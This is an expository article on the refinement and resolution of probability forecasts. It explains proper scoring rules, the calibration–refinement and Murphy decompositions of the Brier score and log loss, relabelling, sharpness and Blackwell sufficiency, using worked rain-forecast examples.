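# Refinement and resolution of probability forecasts: measuring how well a forecaster tells outcomes apart

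## Probability forecasts, proper losses and why calibration is not enough

The refinement of probability forecasts is the degree to which they separate occasions when an event happens from occasions when it does not. Statisticians and meteorologists distinguish it from calibration, the better-known quality, which is how closely the announced probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no refinement, so refinement needs its own measure.

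The usual example is weather forecasting. Each day a forecaster gives a probability that it will rain at a given place the next day, and then it either rains or stays dry. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, point out that the forecaster could also be an economist giving the probability that a commodity's price will rise, or a doctor giving the probability that a patient has a particular disorder. We can judge a forecaster only if the same kind of question comes up many times, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the forecast was good. If the forecaster says 70% and it stays dry, 70% may still have been the right probability.

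DeGroot and Fienberg describe a forecaster by two frequencies, calculated from the joint record of forecasts and outcomes over many days. The first is how often the forecaster uses each value, and the second is how often it rains on the days that received that value. The second frequency, written C, is the calibrated probability of the forecast. If it rained on 60 of the 100 days for which the forecaster said 70%, then C is 60% for that forecast. The frequency of rain over all days is the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology.

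### Losses, and why honesty should pay

To compare forecasters, we need a loss, which is a penalty for each forecast once the outcome is known. Lower losses are better. (DeGroot and Fienberg reverse the sign and call the result a scoring rule, which the forecaster tries to maximise.) Two losses are by far the most common.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and a dry day as 0. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. The same forecast has a log loss of 0.51 bits if it rains and 1.74 bits if it doesn't. The two losses differ most when an extreme forecast is wrong. A 100% forecast on a dry day has a Brier score of 1, the maximum, but an infinite log loss.

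Brier (1950) proposed the squared error as a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, an article from the US Weather Bureau. The original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones. Brier complained that existing verification systems gave forecasters a reason to hedge by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. The squared error removes that incentive, and a short calculation shows why.

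Suppose the chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces x. With probability p it rains and the loss is (1 − x)²; with probability 1 − p it stays dry and the loss is x². The expected loss is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast x does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is zero when x = p and positive for every other x, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. If the chance of rain is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for one hedged to 50%, and 0.30 for one rounded up to 100%.

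A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if only that report achieves the minimum. Log loss is strictly proper because, for a true probability p and a forecast x, the slope of its expected value, −p log₂ x − (1 − p) log₂(1 − x), is zero only at x = p. If the chance of rain is 70%, the expected log loss is 0.88 bits for a forecast of 70% and 1.10 bits for a forecast of 90%.

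Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. When the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who honestly says 70% receives an average penalty of 0.42, while one who says 100% receives only 0.30. Ranking forecasters by this penalty would therefore put the one who exaggerates first.

That is a reason to insist on proper losses even when nobody is trying to game them. DeGroot and Fienberg see little reason to think that forecasters try to optimise their expected score. They want proper rules for ranking forecasters by quality.

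The calculation does not depend on there being a "true probability". If p is the forecaster's own degree of belief, the calculation shows that the forecaster minimizes their expected loss by stating that belief. The phrase "true probability" may be questionable, since tomorrow happens only once. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), doubts that a "true" chance of rain on a given day is a useful notion, and treats a forecast as an estimate of the event itself.

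### The base rate as a yardstick

The same algebra gives the average Brier score of someone who forecasts the same probability c every day. If the base rate is b, the score is (c − b)² + b(1 − b), so the best constant forecast is the base rate. Brier illustrated this with ten actual forecasts, from a period when it rained three times. On the modern scale, forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.21 and forecasting 20% every day 0.22. The actual forecasts scored just under 0.1.

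Meteorologists have called such a constant forecaster "no skill". Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, thinks this a little unfair, since getting the base rate right takes knowledge. A banker, for example, has a fair idea how often personal loans default, while most other people have none. But the constant forecaster doesn't distinguish one occasion from another, so it is a good baseline for comparison.

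A raw loss can mislead unless it is compared with the loss from always forecasting the base rate. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, A with a Brier score of 0.13 and B with 0.23, so A looks far better. But 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. If both had forecast their base rate for every patient, A would have scored 0.09 and B about 0.248. A therefore did worse than the constant forecast, while B did somewhat better, and A's score was lower than B's because A's patients were easier to predict.

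### Calibration and its limits

A forecaster is calibrated if C equals the forecast for every value the forecaster uses. In Dawid's version, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. A user can then take the forecasts at face value.

Dawid proves that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Some forecasters also achieve calibration in practice. Dawid cites work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler in which experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. But calibration is not enough to make a forecaster good, as the standard counterexample shows with two forecasters.

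DeGroot and Fienberg contrast a forecaster who announces the base rate every day with one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, works through the case for 100 days in a place where it rains half the time. The first forecaster says 50% every day, and it rains on 50 of the days. The second says 100% on the 50 wet days and 0% on the 50 dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first tells us only the base rate, while the second tells us which days will be wet. Brier score and log loss both distinguish the two forecasters. The first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 1 bit, and the second gets 0 on both.

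DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, looks at the same two forecasters from the listener's side. You already have a probability for rain, and you will adopt the expert's figure as your own. The useless forecaster repeats your own probability, while the perfect forecaster will move you to 0% or 100%, and you don't know in advance which. DeGroot concludes that the best of the calibrated experts are those whose predictions you are least able to guess beforehand.

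A miscalibrated forecaster can be much better than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, consider weather that alternates strictly between rain and no rain, and a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. The forecasts are miscalibrated, since it always rains after "75%" and never after "25%". Yet their Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the score of a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day. Anyone who noticed the pattern could make the forecasts perfect by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%, but no such replacement can improve a constant 50%, because it is the same on wet and dry days.

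Calibration is also poor evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it with little knowledge of the subject. Dawid describes a forecaster who only counts, giving the probability of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the frequency of rain settles down, this forecaster ends up calibrated, even if rain comes in long spells and taking account of yesterday's weather would have improved every forecast. One has to check the days that follow a rainy day separately to see what the forecaster is missing. Foster and Hart cite a stronger result, published by Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998, that some randomised procedures guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, without using any meteorology.

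### A forecaster who is overconfident and still useful

Most real forecasters lie somewhere between these extremes. Consider one who issues forecasts on 1,000 days and uses only three values.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain (C) | Sum of Brier scores | Sum of log losses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 68 | 314.4 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 200.0 |
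| 10% | 400 | 80 | 20% | 68 | 314.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 186 | 828.8 |

In the first row, 320 of the 90% forecasts came before rain and have a Brier score of 0.01 each, while the other 80 score 0.81 each, for a total of 3.2 + 64.8 = 68. The log loss is 0.152 bits for each of the 320 successes and 3.322 bits for each of the 80 failures. Averaged over all 1,000 forecasts, the Brier score is 0.186 and the log loss is 0.829 bits.

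This forecaster is overconfident, because it rains on only 80% of the days marked 90% and on 20% of the days marked 10%. But the forecasts are still informative. Hearing "90%" should raise a listener's probability of rain from 50% to 80%. Someone who said 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 days but would do worse on both losses, at 0.25 and 1 bit.

If the forecaster becomes more overconfident, saying 99% and 1% on the days that had 90% and 10%, and nothing else changes, the Brier score rises to 0.207 and log loss rises to 1.272 bits. The forecaster still beats someone who says 50% every day on the Brier score, but now does worse on log loss, despite telling the wet days from the dry ones exactly as well as before. A total loss combines how well a forecaster sorts the days with how well they assign probabilities to the sorted groups.

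### Where the idea came from

In 1950, Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with observed frequencies and remarked that a good match does not establish how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster uses each value, and forecasts in the extreme classes are generally the most useful.

The separation came from Sanders (1963), who described forecasting as two acts, sorting the occasions into classes of likelihood and then labelling each class with a probability, and showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of each. Yates believes Sanders was the first to split the score this way. Sanders studied short-range forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and even the inexperienced forecasters showed some skill, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Murphy proposed several further versions of the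 split in 1972 and 1973. The one in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) has three terms, for the uncertainty inherent in the events and for the reliability and resolution of the forecasts.

The work described so far concerned only the Brier score. In papers from 1982 and 1983, DeGroot and Fienberg formally defined refinement as a way of ordering calibrated forecasters, and showed that any strictly proper loss, including log loss, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a decomposition for proper scores in general and says that the 1982 result seems not to be widely known in the atmospheric sciences.

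## Refinement error as remaining entropy, resolution as information gained

A proper loss splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and needs two definitions, the entropy and the divergence of a loss.

### Entropy and divergence

Write L(x, p) for the expected loss of someone who forecasts x when the chance of rain is p. A forecaster who reports the true probability has an expected loss of L(p, p), and this is the entropy of the loss, e(p). The divergence d(x, p) is the extra expected loss from forecasting x instead:

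d(x, p) = L(x, p) − e(p).

For a proper loss this extra is never negative, and for a strictly proper one it is zero only when x = p.

For the Brier score, L(x, p) is (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the divergence and the second is the entropy. The entropy is highest at p = 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

For log loss, the entropy is

e(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

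which is the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, explain it through surprise. Surprise is log loss under another name, so heads on a fair coin is worth one bit and a once-in-a-thousand-years flood about ten. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of someone who knows the right probabilities. Subtracting it from L(x, p) leaves

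d(x, p) = p log₂(p/x) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − x)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the additional surprise in store for someone who believes x.

A divergence need not be symmetric. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, you lose an extra 0.74 bits on average if you forecast 90% when the true probability is 50%, but only 0.53 bits if you forecast 50% when the true probability is 90%. The Brier divergence is 0.16 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if you forecast a 100% chance of rain when there is any chance of a dry day.

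*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* gives a geometric argument, valid for any proper loss, for treating the expected loss of an honest forecaster as a measure of uncertainty. For a fixed forecast x, the expected loss L(x, p) is a straight line in p. The entropy at each p is the height of the lowest of these lines, so the entropy curve can only bend downwards. Mixing days with different chances of rain therefore never lowers the average entropy. Suppose rain has an 80% chance on half the days and a 20% chance on the other half. The Shannon entropy is 0.722 bits if you know which kind of day it is, and 1 bit if you don't, because the chance of rain is then 50%.

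### Calibration error plus refinement error

Now take a forecaster's record and collect all the days that received the same forecast x. It rained on a fraction C of them. The average loss on those days is C times the loss for rain plus 1 − C times the loss for a dry day. That is the formula for the expected loss with C in place of p, so the average is L(x, C). By the definition of divergence,

L(x, C) = d(x, C) + e(C).

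This is true for each forecast value the forecaster uses. Averaging over the values, weighted by the number of days each one covers, gives

average loss = average of d(x, C) + average of e(C).

The average of d(x, C) is the calibration error. The average of e(C) is the refinement error.

The argument is exact, and it does not use a "true" chance of rain, because C is a frequency in the record. Foster and Hart (2025) prove the result for a finite record and any proper loss in *Proper Calibeating*. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves the corresponding statement about long-run expectations, where C is the probability of rain given the forecast. Both proofs cover events with more than two outcomes.

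For the Brier score, calibration error is the average of (x − C)² and refinement error is the average of C(1 − C). For log loss, calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between forecasts and their calibrated probabilities. Refinement error is the average Shannon entropy of C, or the conditional entropy of the outcome given the forecast. It measures, in bits, the average uncertainty about rain that remains for a listener who has heard the forecast and knows how often it rains after that forecast.

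Over 1,000 days of forecasts, the overconfident forecaster averaged a Brier score of 0.186 and a log loss of 0.829 bits. These scores divide as follows.

| Forecast | C | Share of days | Brier divergence | Brier entropy | Log-loss divergence (bits) | Log-loss entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 |
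| 10% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.722 |
| Average | | | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.051 | 0.778 |

Calibration error is 0.008 on the Brier score and 0.051 bits on log loss, while refinement error is 0.178 and 0.778 bits. The forecaster's overconfidence therefore accounts for only about 4% of the Brier score and 6% of the log loss. The rest is refinement error, which remains because each group contains both rainy and dry days. It rained on 80 of the 400 days marked 10%, and changing the forecast to 20% for all 400 would fix the calibration but wouldn't help distinguish those 80 days from the other 320.

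When this forecaster switched to forecasts of 99% and 1%, the groups of days stayed the same, so refinement error did not change. All of the increase in loss came from calibration error, which rose to 0.029 and 0.495 bits.

Refinement error is calculated from the entropy of C, which is easy to confuse with the entropy of the announced forecasts. Weijs and colleagues call the latter the perceived uncertainty. It is the average log loss the forecaster expects, which is 0.469 bits for someone who says 90%. Over the 1,000 days, the forecaster who said 90%, 50% and 10% would have expected 0.575 bits, well below the 0.829 they actually got. An overconfident forecaster can make the perceived uncertainty as small as they like, but refinement error depends on what happened.

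### Uncertainty, resolution and the three-part form

Refinement error measures how much uncertainty remains after the forecasts. To find how much the forecasts removed, we also need to know how much there was at the start.

Someone who forecasts the base rate b every day has an average loss of e(b). This is the uncertainty term, and no forecaster affects it. We can also work out the same person's loss group by group, using the groups of days that the original forecaster's announcements create. In a group where it rains with frequency C, forecasting b has an average loss of L(b, C), or e(C) + d(b, C). The total has to come out the same whichever way we count, so

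e(b) = average of e(C) + average of d(b, C).

The average of e(C) is refinement error. The average of d(b, C) is resolution, and it measures how far the frequencies of rain in the different groups lie from the base rate. Refinement error is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, and the full split is

average loss = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution is never negative because divergences are never negative. For a strictly proper loss, resolution is zero only if it rains equally often after every forecast.

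For the Brier score, this is Murphy's three-term split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), and resolution is the average of (C − b)², which is the variance of C because C averages to b. According to Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Murphy's derivation was long, repeatedly solving quadratic equations and appealing to geometry.

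By the law of total variance, the variance of the outcome, b(1 − b), is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, accordingly treats resolution as a generalisation of the part of the variance that the forecasts explain.

A graph of C against the forecast, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, also shows these terms. Calibration error is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. The overconfident forecaster's points are at 20%, 50% and 80% on the vertical axis, and the base rate is 50%. Resolution is therefore 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.072, and the Brier score is 0.250 − 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.186.

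For log loss, uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the base rate, and refinement error is the conditional entropy of the outcome given the forecast. Resolution is the difference between them, which is by definition the mutual information between forecast and outcome. It is the average number of bits by which the forecast reduces a listener's uncertainty about rain. In the example, a listener who knows the forecaster's record gains 0.278 bits from hearing "90%" or "10%" and nothing from hearing "50%". The average gain over all days is 0.222 bits, and the log loss is 1.000 − 0.222 + 0.051 = 0.829.

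Steven Weijs, Ronald van Nooijen and Nick van de Giesen set out this version in 2010, in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*. They wanted to give meteorologists, who were used to Murphy's three terms, the same terms for log loss. In *Information Theory for Risk-based Water System Operation* (2011), Weijs reads the equation as a balance of information, in which resolution is correct information that lowers a listener's initial uncertainty and calibration error is wrong information that raises it again.

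A forecaster beats the base rate exactly when resolution exceeds calibration error. This is why forecasts of 99% and 1% beat the base rate on the Brier score but not on log loss. On the Brier score, their resolution is 0.072 and their calibration error is 0.029. On log loss, their resolution (correct information) is 0.222 bits and their calibration error (wrong information) is 0.495 bits.

Weijs and colleagues consider the extreme case of forecasts that express no uncertainty. If a hydrologist predicts a river flow of exactly 200 cubic metres per second and the actual flow is 210, the forecast, taken literally, gave zero probability to what happened. Its log loss is infinite, and the average loss stays infinite however good later forecasts are. Yet such forecasts usually have positive resolution, since high predictions tend to precede high flows. Weijs and colleagues think people still use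 them because hardly anyone takes them literally. A user who hears "200" spreads some probability over nearby values without thinking about it, which removes much of the wrong information.

The Brier terms and the log-loss terms usually lead to similar conclusions, and Weijs calls the Brier terms second-order approximations of the log-loss terms. For the entropy, the approximation comes from the fact that −ln p is roughly 1 − p when p is near 1. Replacing −ln p with 1 − p, and −ln(1 − p) with p, turns the Shannon entropy in natural units into 2p(1 − p), which is the entropy of the Brier score on Brier's original doubled scale. The approximation is poor for rare events, where −ln p is large but 1 − p is at most 1, and the two losses can rank two forecasters differently on refinement.

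### The lowest loss that relabelling can reach

Refinement error can also be defined without entropy. Suppose a listener replaces each forecast with a number of their choice, always using the same number for the same forecast. Refinement error is the lowest average loss the listener can achieve this way.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Rethinking Early Stopping* for any proper loss and any number of outcomes. If the listener replaces x with g(x), the days that shared a forecast still share one, so their C stays the same. The average loss on those days becomes L(g(x), C). Because the loss is proper, this is at least e(C), and the listener reaches e(C) by choosing g(x) = C. The best table therefore replaces every forecast with its calibrated probability, and the remaining loss is the average of e(C).

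Foster and Hart add that the same table is best for every proper loss, so a listener doesn't have to know whether someone will judge the forecasts by the Brier score, log loss or another proper loss.

Calibration error is the loss that relabelling can remove. Uncertainty is the lowest loss of any constant forecast, and resolution is how much lower the loss is with the best relabelling than with the best constant forecast. Siegert uses these relations to calculate the decomposition from only three average losses.

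| Forecasts | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As issued: 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.186 | 0.829 |
| Relabelled with C: 80%, 50%, 20% | 0.178 | 0.778 |
| Base rate every day: 50% | 0.250 | 1.000 |

Relabelling the issued forecasts saves 0.008 and 0.051 bits, which is the calibration error. The relabelled forecasts beat the base rate by 0.072 and 0.222 bits, which is the resolution. With a real record one has to estimate C, and the table that fits past days best will do somewhat worse on new ones.

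Under the relabelling definition, any relabelling that keeps different forecasts different leaves refinement error unchanged, because the listener can undo it. If the forecaster in the example had said 10% on all the days that should have had 90%, and the reverse, the Brier score would be 0.570, more than twice that of the base rate, but refinement error would still be 0.178. The labels don't have to be numbers. If the forecaster had raised a red, amber or green flag, the flags would have no Brier score, but their refinement error would also be 0.178. Berta and colleagues make the same point about the internal activity of a neural network, which has a refinement error although it is not a probability.

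Merging labels is different because nobody can undo it. Suppose the forecaster uses a single number for the 600 days that had 90% or 50%. It rained on 420 of them, so C is 70% for the merged group. Refinement error rises from 0.178 to 0.190 on the Brier score and from 0.778 to 0.818 bits on log loss, whichever number the forecaster chooses. Berta and colleagues prove that no relabelling lowers refinement error.

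That is why a low calibration error is much easier to get than a low refinement error. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Pohle uses imaginary forecasters to separate repairable from unrepairable faults. They forecast the sum of a signal and a disturbance, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. The first knows nothing, always forecasts 0, and has an average loss of 2. The second sees the signal, forecasts its value, and has an average loss of 1. The third also sees the signal but always gets its sign wrong. Pohle calculates a calibration error of 4 for this forecaster, whose average loss is 2 − 1 + 4 = 5. This is the highest loss of the three, but anyone who notices the mistake can reduce it to 1 by flipping the sign.

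Pohle's noisily informed forecaster sees only a blurred version of the signal and reports it as if it were exact. If the blur has a variance of ½, the average loss is 1.5, which is much lower than 5, but the best possible correction, which shrinks every forecast by a third, lowers it only to 1.33. The blur removes a third of the resolution, and relabelling the forecasts cannot restore it.

Foster and Hart connect the two terms to decisions. Any decision problem defines a proper loss, which is the loss to someone who acts as if the forecast were right. Calibration error is then that person's regret, or how much lower their loss would have been if they had chosen the best action for each forecast value, given how often the event followed it.

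A farmer will lose £100 if it rains but can prevent the loss by paying £30 in advance. Protecting the crop is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 30%. With the example forecasts, the farmer protects it on the 90% and 50% days but not on the 10% days, when the real chance is 20%. This costs £26 a day on average, compared with £30 for protecting the crop every day. The farmer has no regret and gains £4 from the forecaster's resolution. A second farmer, facing the same loss but paying only £15 for protection, should protect the crop every day because the chance of rain is never below 20%. This farmer instead leaves it unprotected when the forecast is 10%, and pays an average of £17 a day rather than £15. For the second farmer, the forecasts have no resolution and a calibration error of £2.

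### Sharpness is not resolution

Sharpness is how far the forecasts lie from the base rate, or how close they come to 0% and 100%, whether or not they are right. It is easy to confuse with resolution because the two increase together when a forecaster is calibrated. Each forecast then equals its calibrated probability C, so the variance of the forecasts is the variance of C.

Sharpness and resolution can differ when forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster tosses a coin each day, giving a 100% chance of rain for heads and 0% for tails. These forecasts are as sharp as possible, but it rains on half the days after either one. C is therefore always 50%, resolution is zero, and refinement error is at its maximum of 0.25 on the Brier score and 1 bit on log loss. The forecasts also have a calibration error of 0.25 on the Brier score, for a total of 0.5,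 and an infinite calibration error on log loss. The best possible relabelling would change both forecasts to 50%, the base rate.

The opposite case arises if the forecaster who said 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one says 51% and 49% instead. These forecasts have almost no sharpness, and their Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But their resolution is the highest possible, because they still separate every wet day from every dry one.

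In the running example, the variance of the announced forecasts is 0.128 and the variance of C is 0.072, so the forecasts are sharper than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. Changing the forecasts to 99% and 1% raises sharpness to 0.192 but does not increase resolution.

For this reason, sharpness alone is not a good goal. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed the sharpness principle, which says that a good forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Alexander Tsyplakov later proved it for forecasts that are calibrated in the sense used here, but doubted that it was much use in practice, since real forecasts are rarely calibrated perfectly. Pohle addresses this by replacing sharpness with resolution. Low loss then means high resolution and low calibration error, whether or not either is perfect, and the sharpness principle is the special case where calibration error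 is zero.

### A map of the names

The names for these terms vary between fields, and one name sometimes refers to different terms. Meteorologists usually call calibration error "reliability", so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Weijs and colleagues remark that "unreliability" would be more accurate.

"Sharpness" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. Berta and colleagues use it for what Murphy called resolution, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* gives "sharpness term" as another name for the same quantity. In the sharpness principle, the word describes only the announced forecasts. The coin-tossing forecaster has zero sharpness in the first sense and maximum sharpness in the second.

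The meaning of "resolution" varies less. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes it as the ability to sort events into subsets with different frequencies, which fits Murphy's formula. Refinement error has no settled name in meteorology, but *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* uses "potential score" for the same quantity, the best score that recalibration could achieve.

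| Term | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | average of d(x, C) | reliability (Murphy); miscalibration (Pohle); calibration score (Foster and Hart); wrong information (Weijs) |
| Refinement error | average of e(C) | refinement score (Foster and Hart); potential score; conditional entropy, for log loss |
| Resolution | average of d(b, C) | sharpness (Berta and colleagues); correct information (Weijs); mutual information, for log loss |
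| Uncertainty | e(b) | entropy of the climatology |

Log loss is also called the logarithmic score, the ignorance score, cross-entropy and, in the work of Weijs, the divergence score. Some writers subtract from every loss the loss of a forecaster who is certain and right. This doesn't change log loss or the Brier score, because such a forecaster's loss is zero under both.

### Why base rates get in the way of comparisons

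Refinement error can never exceed uncertainty, which depends on the base rate. A low refinement error may therefore only mean that the cases were easy, as with Yates's two diagnosticians. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, someone who forecasts 1% every day has a refinement error of 0.0099 on the Brier score and 0.081 bits on log loss. The forecaster in the running example has far higher refinement errors, 0.178 on the Brier score and 0.778 bits on log loss.

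Comparing the refinement errors of two forecasters is therefore meaningless if their question sets had different base rates. Comparing raw resolution has the opposite problem, since even a perfect forecaster in the desert, where there was so little uncertainty to remove, has a resolution of only 0.0099.

One remedy is to divide resolution by uncertainty, which gives the share of the initial uncertainty that the forecasts could remove once relabelled. Whatever the base rate, this share is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the same probability and 1 for one who separates wet days from dry ones completely. In the running example it is 29% on the Brier score and 22% on log loss. Weijs notes that for log loss and yes-or-no events, this ratio equals a skill score that Bodo Ahrens and André Walser had already proposed.

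Meteorologists more often report a skill score equal to resolution minus calibration error, all divided by uncertainty. In the example, it is 26% on the Brier score and 17% on log loss. This score measures how much a listener gains by taking the forecasts at face value, and it can be negative.

Dividing by uncertainty puts every question set on the same scale from 0 to 1, but the base rate still affects the result. For example, a forecaster might say "rain" before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones, and keep exactly these rates in three places with different climates.

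| Base rate | C after "rain" | C after "dry" | Refinement error, Brier | Refinement error, log loss (bits) | Resolution ÷ uncertainty, Brier | Resolution ÷ uncertainty, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.722 | 36% | 28% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | 0.075 | 0.364 | 17% | 22% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | 0.010 | 0.069 | 2% | 15% |

The forecaster has the lowest refinement error in the driest place but also removes the smallest share of the uncertainty there, especially as measured by the Brier score. This happens even though the forecaster responds to wet and dry days in the same way everywhere. When rain is rare, most forecasts of rain are false alarms, even if the forecaster predicts rain on only one dry day in five, so a listener who hears one is still far from certain that it will rain.

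A second problem is that a question set may mix subjects with different base rates. Suppose half the questions are on a subject where events happen 90% of the time, and half are on one where they happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who recognises the subject and gives its base rate removes 64% of the uncertainty on the Brier score and 53% on log loss, without distinguishing any two questions on the same subject. Whether that deserves credit depends on what we want to find out, but we shouldn't count it as insight into individual cases.

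Siegert advises choosing a more demanding reference than the overall base rate when the events follow an obvious pattern, such as a season or a trend. Siegert tried this on forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, made by an American climate model one to three months ahead. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity and is measured in degrees here. With the long-run distribution of temperatures as the reference, uncertainty was 0.215 degrees and resolution was 0.079, or 37% of the uncertainty. But European summers had been getting warmer, so the previous summer was a useful guide to the next. With a reference that used the previous summer, uncertainty fell to 0.179 degrees and resolution to 0.043, or 24%. The loss after recalibration, which is the refinement error, was 0.136 degrees both times because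 it doesn't depend on the reference.

Even two question sets with the same base rate may not be equally predictable. Uncertainty is 1 bit both for tosses of a fair coin and for rain in a town where half the days are wet, but nobody can get any resolution on the coin, while a good meteorologist can get plenty on the rain. A forecaster who removes only a small share of the uncertainty may therefore have missed useful information, or there may have been none to find.

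## When one forecaster is more refined than another

The Brier score and log loss can rank two forecasters differently on refinement, even when both predict the same events. But some rankings are the same under every strictly proper loss. For example, a forecaster who completely separates wet days from dry ones ranks above one who says 50% every day. DeGroot and Fienberg defined refinement, without using a loss, as an ordering that covers clear cases like this one.

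### Imitating a forecaster by adding noise

A calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as a calibrated forecaster B if someone could use only A's forecasts and dice rolls to produce calibrated forecasts that use each value as often as B does.

Suppose forecaster X says 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. Another forecaster, R, says 80% on 40% of days, 50% on 20% of days and 20% on 40% of days. Both are calibrated. R's forecasts are those of the overconfident forecaster in the running example, after relabelling. X can imitate R by replacing its usual forecast with 50% on a randomly chosen fifth of days. X then says 80% on 40% of days and 20% on another 40%. The remaining days come equally from X's original 80% days and 20% days, so it rains on half of them and the 50% forecast is calibrated. R can't imitate X, because R can't tell which of its 50% days should get 80% and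 which should get 20%.

In symbols, let f(x) be the share of days on which A says x, let g(y) be the share on which B says y, and let h(y|x) be the probability that the imitator says y after hearing x. A is at least as refined as B if some choice of h satisfies two conditions for every y:

sum over x of h(y|x) f(x) = g(y),

sum over x of h(y|x) x f(x) = y g(y).

The first condition means that the imitator says y as often as B does. The second means that it rains on a fraction y of the days when the imitator says y, so the imitation is calibrated. Without the second condition, someone who hears "50%" every day could toss a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, and give each forecast as often as a perfect forecaster does.

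DeGroot compares the imitation to passing A's forecasts through a noisy channel. The imitation has the same statistical properties as B's forecasts but needn't match them on any particular day. It still has the same average loss as B because, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* points out, the average loss depends only on how often each forecast occurs with each outcome.

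DeGroot shows that if A's and B's forecasts cost the same, you should choose A's, whatever decision you plan to use them for, because you can do as well on average with the imitation as with B's actual forecasts.

The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, while the least refined always gives the base rate. Rounding changes the least refined forecast slightly. If the base rate is 34% and only multiples of 10% are allowed, the least refined calibrated forecaster says 30% on 60% of days and 40% on the rest, without knowing anything about which days are wetter.

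### Sufficiency, and forecasters who are not calibrated

The idea came from the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out in the early 1950s how to compare experiments. An experiment produces a result whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Blackwell called one experiment sufficient for another if randomising its results reproduces the probabilities of the other's results in every state. For rain forecasts, the states are rain and no rain, and the result is the forecast. A is sufficient for B if the same randomisation of A's forecasts reproduces the frequencies of B's forecasts for both wet days and dry days.

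This definition does not use the forecasts' numerical values, so it also covers forecasters who are not calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that we can check for sufficiency by replacing every forecast with its calibrated probability C and comparing the results as before. For calibrated forecasters, sufficiency is therefore the same as refinement. The overconfident forecaster who says 90%, 50% and 10% ties with R. The forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is sufficient for every forecaster.

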